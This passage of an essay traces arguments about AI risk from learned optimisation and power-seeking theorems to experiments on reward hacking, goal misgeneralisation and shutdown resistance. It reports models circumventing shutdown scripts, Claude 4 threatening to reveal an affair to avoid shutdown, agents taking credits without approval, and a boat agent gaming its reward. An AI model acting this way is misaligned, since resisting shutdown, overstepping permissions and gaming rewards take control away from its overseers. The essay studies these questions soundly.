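Christiano's essay also answered people who said it was too early to prepare. If a safety method depends on a detail of future AI that nobody knows yet, he argued, researchers can bet on the most likely possibility. If that bet has a 25 percent chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as efficient, so they gain fairly little by waiting. McCarthy had wanted to wait until people knew enough to build the machine, and Christiano thought they might already know enough. He guessed that in 1990 someone forced to describe a concrete route to human-level AI could have given the one his essay considered a 10 to 20 percent chance. By 2016 researchers could run early versions of it.

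Some researchers at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, thought it was probably infeasible to make such a system safe, but the institute had also started to plan for one. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the text of a 2016 talk, sets out a research agenda for advanced systems that resemble the machine learning of the time.

### Goals that nobody chose

The older writers had mostly assumed that a machine's goal came from its designer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explained how a network could acquire a goal that nobody gave it. It defined an optimiser as a system that searches possible plans or outputs for those that score highest on an objective represented inside the system. A training program is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that lower the loss. The network it produces usually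 isn't one. An image classifier such as AlexNet is like a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle because a person designed it to, but doesn't search for anything.

If a task rewards planning, however, training might produce a network that runs a search itself, which Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimiser. Its objective has to give good results in training, but it can differ from what the programmers rewarded. They imagined an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record would look the same either way. The difference would show only in a maze with blue doors and some other red object.

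This divides the problem into outer alignment, which means choosing a training measure that matches what people want, and inner alignment, which means getting the network's own objective to match that measure. Wiener and Omohundro had written about machines that follow a bad instruction exactly, which is a failure of outer alignment. A network can fail at inner alignment even if the training measure is perfect.

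Hubinger and colleagues' main analogy was the one with evolution and birth control that Garfinkel mentioned in his interview. They did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and they said that researchers understood very poorly what makes training produce an optimiser. The paper therefore explained how the danger could arise in trained networks without showing that it was likely.

Three years later, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, complained that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI. They restated the whole case for a system built roughly as GPT-4 was. Developers first train a network to predict large amounts of data, then adjust it by reinforcement learning, using people's ratings of its output as the reward. Their argument runs as follows:

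1. Raters reward output that looks good to them, so training also rewards output that fools them. In an earlier experiment, people rated a simulated claw on how well it grabbed a ball. The program learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera, where it only seemed to be grasping the ball.
2. A capable network learns facts about itself and its training. An early version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of hard questions on such matters. A network with this knowledge could exploit mistakes in the ratings only when it predicts that nobody will notice.
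3. The network learns goals that reach beyond its training tasks. InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions in English, also followed them in French.
4. Goals with a wide reach give the network reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. They also give it a reason to behave well during training, so that its developers will deploy it and training will leave its goals alone.

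The French example is good evidence that training can instil something general, but the trait that spread from English to French was obedience, which the developers wanted. Ngo and colleagues also took no firm position on how far existing networks have goals. They argued that planning uses limited data efficiently, so developers would increasingly build systems that plan.

### Instrumental convergence without a utility function

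Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because its designer gave it a goal that it can't achieve once it is off. For a trained network, the argument also requires that training, rather than a designer, gives the network a goal, and that this goal favours staying on in situations the network has never met.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many simplified environments where an agent can be shut down, the best strategy for most possible reward functions is to stay on and keep options open. The result applied to perfect planners, and they hoped later work would extend it to trained systems. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They showed it is enough for the decision procedure to be "retargetable", meaning roughly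 that a change of settings could point it at many different outcomes.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, dealt directly with training. They defined the training-compatible goal set as all the goals under which the agent's behaviour in training would have been the best possible. In the maze example, this set would include both "reach doors" and "reach red things". They then put the agent in a new situation where it could shut down or carry on.

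An example with invented numbers shows how the proof works. The agent can shut down or enter one of three rooms, where it can stay. It values later rewards less than earlier ones, so staying in a room for good is worth about five visits. If its goal gives 10 points for being shut down and 1 point per visit to any room, shutting down earns 10 and staying earns 5, so it shuts down. If the 10 points are swapped with the 1 point for the first room, staying there earns 50 and shutting down earns 1, so it stays on. The same swap works for the other two rooms. The agent never saw these states in training, so all four goals fit its training behaviour equally well. For each goal that favours shutdown, there are at least three that favour staying on. With n rooms, the share of goals that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + 1), or 99 percent for 99 rooms.

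The asymmetry arises because an agent can get reward from a room repeatedly but can be shut down only once. No goal in the example mentions survival, so this part of Omohundro's argument still holds. But Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, that training picks this goal at random from the goals compatible with training, that the agent cares a lot about the distant future, and that the new situation shares no reachable states with training. Random choice is the hardest assumption to accept, because developers choose training data and methods to get particular behaviour.

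Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds another gap in the argument from the theory to catastrophe. An agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and survival can help one goal while harming another. The case for extinction needs agents that resist shutdown even when their actions are about to cause a disaster, and a disaster would ruin many of the goals an agent might have. An agent with no concern for people would lose nothing by it, but then the argument depends on showing that training produces such agents, which instrumental convergence doesn't do.

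Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, accepts that power is useful for most goals but doubts how much this predicts about an agent's behavior, because in many situations no option clearly gives the agent more power than the others. He expects this to predict behavior best when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, a situation that nobody can safely stage in an experiment.

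### The boat and the coin

*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, published by OpenAI in December 2016, describes the best-known example of reward misspecification, which means training a system on a measure that it can satisfy without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand that the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

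DeepMind (2020) explained the mistake as a problem with reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Some kinds of shaping are safe. If the game had awarded points for progress along the course and deducted the same number for going backwards, a full circle would have earned nothing. But the targets gave points on every lap, so circling became the best strategy.

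The boat is a real case of Wiener's machine, which pursues exactly the goal it has. It also shows that an agent can do this with little understanding. But anyone watching the game could see the fault, and OpenAI thought a small amount of human feedback might have prevented it. Garfinkel had expected developers to catch failures of this sort. Failures are harder to catch when the system's output is too complicated for people to judge at a glance. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games with hidden loopholes, which language models trained by reinforcement often learned to exploit although nobody had told them to.

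When Garfinkel gave his 2020 interview, the idea that a system might competently pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar conditions still rested on the analogy with evolution. A year later, Langosco, Koch, Krueger and colleagues (2021) produced the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent scored 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

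Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had apparently learned to go right. The reward had been correct throughout, so this was a failure of inner alignment, or at least something that looks like one from outside. They inferred the goal from the agent's behaviour and did not show that the network represents a goal or searches for ways to reach it.

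Another of their experiments comes closer to instrumental convergence. An agent collected keys in a maze and earned a reward only for opening chests with them. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When they reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time and earned no extra reward. It treated a useful resource as an end in itself. Omohundro's robot gathers resources because it has worked out that they help, whereas this agent kept gathering them when they no longer did. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want with what they believe will get it. They built a simple example in which even a slight mixture leads to severe misalignment.

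The CoinRun experiments also gave encouraging results. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels, the agent became much better at seeking it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. These fixes were simple, but the experimenters knew which coincidence to break because they had created it. A developer training a system on millions of tasks would have to guess which coincidences matter.

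### Do language models try to survive?

The experiments with boats and keys are far from showing that a machine would resist being switched off. Since 2025, researchers have looked for that behaviour in language models, many of them trained heavily with reinforcement learning. The most dramatic results depended on how the experimenters worded the scenario.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Thorstad recounts that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown instruction took priority over everything else cut its rate to 2 percent. When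 two DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, explained to three leading models that they could let the shutdown happen by continuing to request problems, the resistance vanished. It also vanished when the models learned that they would be wiped and replaced by a better system, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they feared being replaced.

Even if the models resisted shutdown only to finish the maths, the result still bears on self-preservation, because Omohundro's robot also resists shutdown only so that it can go on playing chess. But an instruction easily stopped the behaviour, which does count against the old argument. A strict maximiser of solved problems would treat a request to shut down as one more obstacle, whereas most of these models treated it as part of the task.

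The wording mattered as much in a survival simulation. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that when two agents were running out of energy, GPT-4o agents attacked the other agent in 83.3 percent of trials, but in only 16.7 percent when the prompt described the situation as a game. GPT-4.1, two smaller OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in either version. The percentages and the spread of the results are consistent with six trials per condition, which would make the GPT-4o comparison five attacks against one.

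In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) designed a more realistic test. They gave ten models seven office jobs on a computer, such as keeping a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut that gained resources, evaded a control or kept a system running. For example, a model could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. They ran every job under eight conditions, with 210 runs per condition.

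| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, with success described as critical | 4 |
| Critical, with a threat to the system's existence | 3 |
| Rules left vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

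The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did, while two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. The results fit a modest version of instrumental convergence, since the models used the shortcut when it helped, especially when nothing else would work, and almost never when it was useless. Mentioning high stakes or a threat to the model's existence made no difference, so there is no sign that the models valued survival for its own sake.

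The models also differed in what they did when the official route failed. When the budget was 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. In a follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy cut violations in the blocked condition from 13 of 18 runs to 4. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. However, other researchers have found that models sometimes deceive their overseers or behave better when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in such experiments is weaker evidence than it looks.

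These studies compare finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the behaviour. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, followed one model through its training. They used OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model whose developers released snapshots from many stages. It learned first by imitating examples, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement, with rewards for answers a computer can check, such as solutions to maths problems. At each stage the researchers gave it the same 76 written tasks and asked another AI model to judge whether its answers contained reasoning such as plans to avoid shutdown or copy itself.

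| Stage of training | Tasks with such reasoning, out of 76 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| After imitation | 19 | 25.0% |
| After comparing answers | 29 | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 35 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 17 | 22.4% |
| End of reinforcement | 9 | 11.8% |

If reinforcement steadily made a model more inclined to seek power, the last row should have shown the highest rate. The peak at step 200 is doubtful, because two AI judges agreed on only 55 percent of answers there, about what chance would give, compared with 88 percent at the end. A larger model in the same family also had a lower rate at the end (22.4 percent) than after imitation (35.5 percent).

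The result covers only what two related models wrote in answer to 76 prompts. A system has little use for money or influence when solving a maths problem with a definite answer, so Alparslan and colleagues suggest that training on such problems may not create the open-ended pressure that other reinforcement learning could. Ngo and colleagues cite an earlier study with a contrasting result, in which larger models with more training on human feedback expressed more desire to gain resources and protect their goals. The two studies suggest that the effect depends on what developers reward, but neither establishes a general law about reinforcement learning.

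*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and rates the evidence as weakly positive. In one, 16 models faced invented crises in which a harmful act was the only way to protect their goals. The best-known result, which Thorstad also describes, is that Claude 4 threatened to reveal a supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. The models sometimes reasoned from the organisation's interest rather than their own. Neither study tested for quieter behaviour, such as gathering resources long before any threat appears, though that is what Omohundro and Bostrom mainly predicted.

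*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a cleaner test. A model sees the same performance figures twice, once as the system facing replacement and once as its proposed replacement. Nothing else changes, so if the model recommends keeping the old system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its role must have affected its advice. Researchers don't have to interpret what the model says about its motives. But the change in advice could reflect either a concern for survival or a habit of arguing for whichever role the prompt assigns.

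### What GPT-4 showed about human values

Language models have weakened one part of the old case. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that people at MIRI used to see two separate difficulties. One was writing down a function that ranks outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The other was making a machine care about that function. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions and usually does what people mean when they ask it for something. Barnett concluded that specifying human values was easier than MIRI had portrayed it, and that its researchers should consider alignment somewhat easier too.

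His evidence included a talk by Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses an example from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom keeps going until it floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI and attributed the flood to a goal that left out other things Mickey cared about. A language model given the same task would probably stop when the cauldron was full.

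According to Barnett, Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had never doubted a superintelligent machine would understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care. Barnett agreed that they had always said this, but he thought they had also said that specifying values was hard, and the texts he quotes support him. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of another writer's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had expected AI to use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early.

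Many readers thought Barnett was accusing MIRI of believing that AI would not understand people, though he had explicitly said he wasn't. A year later he restated his point more simply, writing that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly expected a general AI to follow a slightly flawed goal to its logical extreme, and that language models usually don't behave like that. One reader agreed that opinion had shifted, but thought GPT-3 had already been an important reason for it.

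Barnett was largely right about the history, but it is less clear how reassuring that is. A rough grasp of human values may be good enough for a chatbot and still fail in a system that searches very hard for ways around it. Ngo and colleagues imagine a system that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its concept of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a strong enough search for profitable plans will probably find some that fit its concept but not ours. GPT-4 is not evidence about that situation, because it doesn't search nearly so hard.

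Deep learning made powerful AI seem closer, but it also undermined the old picture of AI as a genie that takes requests too literally. Someone who became worried in 2023 because chatbots were so capable, but still pictured the danger as a machine misreading a request for paperclips, had overlooked the evidence against that picture.

### Counting possible goals

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a different argument, one that applies specifically to trained systems. They were answering a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on "schemers", AIs that behave well in training in order to gain power later. According to the counting argument, a schemer could have almost any final goal, since nearly every goal gives it a reason to behave well for now, while an AI that isn't a schemer has to have benign goals. There are many more possible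 schemers, so training is more likely to produce one.

But the same reasoning would prove that deep learning doesn't work. There are 10³⁰⁰⁰ ways to put 1,000 new photographs into 1,000 categories, and almost all of them are nonsense. A network could fit its training examples perfectly and still sort the new photographs in any of these ways. Yet AlexNet was usually right about photographs it had never seen. Training strongly favours some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one it will produce. Garfinkel had made the same point with his example of aeroplane windows.

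This objection also weakens Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, since they assumed that training picks a goal at random. CoinRun is a fair test of that assumption. Even after the experimenters moved the coin in 2 percent of levels, countless strange goals still fitted the training data, such as seeking the coin in every training level and running away from it elsewhere. The agent learned to seek the coin instead. In a related experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time. Counting the possible goals would not have predicted this consistent preference for colour over shape.

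Carlsmith also had a weaker version of the argument, which doesn't assume that training picks goals at random. If many goals would produce good behaviour in training, and nobody knows which of them training favours, the bad ones deserve some real probability. Belrose and Pope's objection is weaker against this version, because AlexNet's success shows only that training favours the right answer on pictures like those it has seen. The original CoinRun agent also had a systematic preference, but for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that bring rewards more often. The outcome therefore depends on whether "do what people mean" is easier for a network to learn than its likely substitutes. It may well be for language models, which first learn to predict human writing, and Barnett's evidence points that way.

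### A book about systems that are grown

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AI systems as "grown", because engineers run the training process without deciding what the result will want. Penguin's page for the book presents it as a call to halt development immediately. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply, summarises the central thesis as the claim that AIs trained by methods like today's would have preferences very different from human ones, and that once they were more powerful than people, they would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

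The book's argument differs from the one Yudkowsky made in 2002 about a seed AI that programmers would design part by part. It doesn't need a written utility function or a genie that takes its instructions literally. It relies instead on the step that Hubinger and colleagues worked out in 2019, that training can leave a system with goals nobody chose, and it uses the same analogy with evolution. So it would be unfair to say the book ignores deep learning. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a critical review in *Asterisk* magazine, grants that the book is "more up-to-date" than its authors' earlier writing. But she finds it "significantly less coherent", with examples that don't quite make sense and premises it doesn't fully explain. *Contra Collier on IABIED* agrees with her that details matter, but prefers other critical reviews that kept the larger argument in view.

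*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the more serious complaint that the book offers no theory that data could refute. This is partly fair. The thesis is about systems more powerful than people, so Yudkowsky and Soares could accept every result from OLMo-3 or the office jobs without changing their conclusion. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, which behaves well until it no longer needs its makers, has the same problem. But the claim that training leaves unintended goals can be tested now. CoinRun supports it, and the 2 percent repair suggests such goals can sometimes be easy to remove.

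*The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, opens with a post by Yudkowsky from 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke. In it he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". ChatGPT came out eight months later, so the chatbots that changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds can't have caused Yudkowsky's despair, though earlier results such as AlphaGo may have contributed to it.
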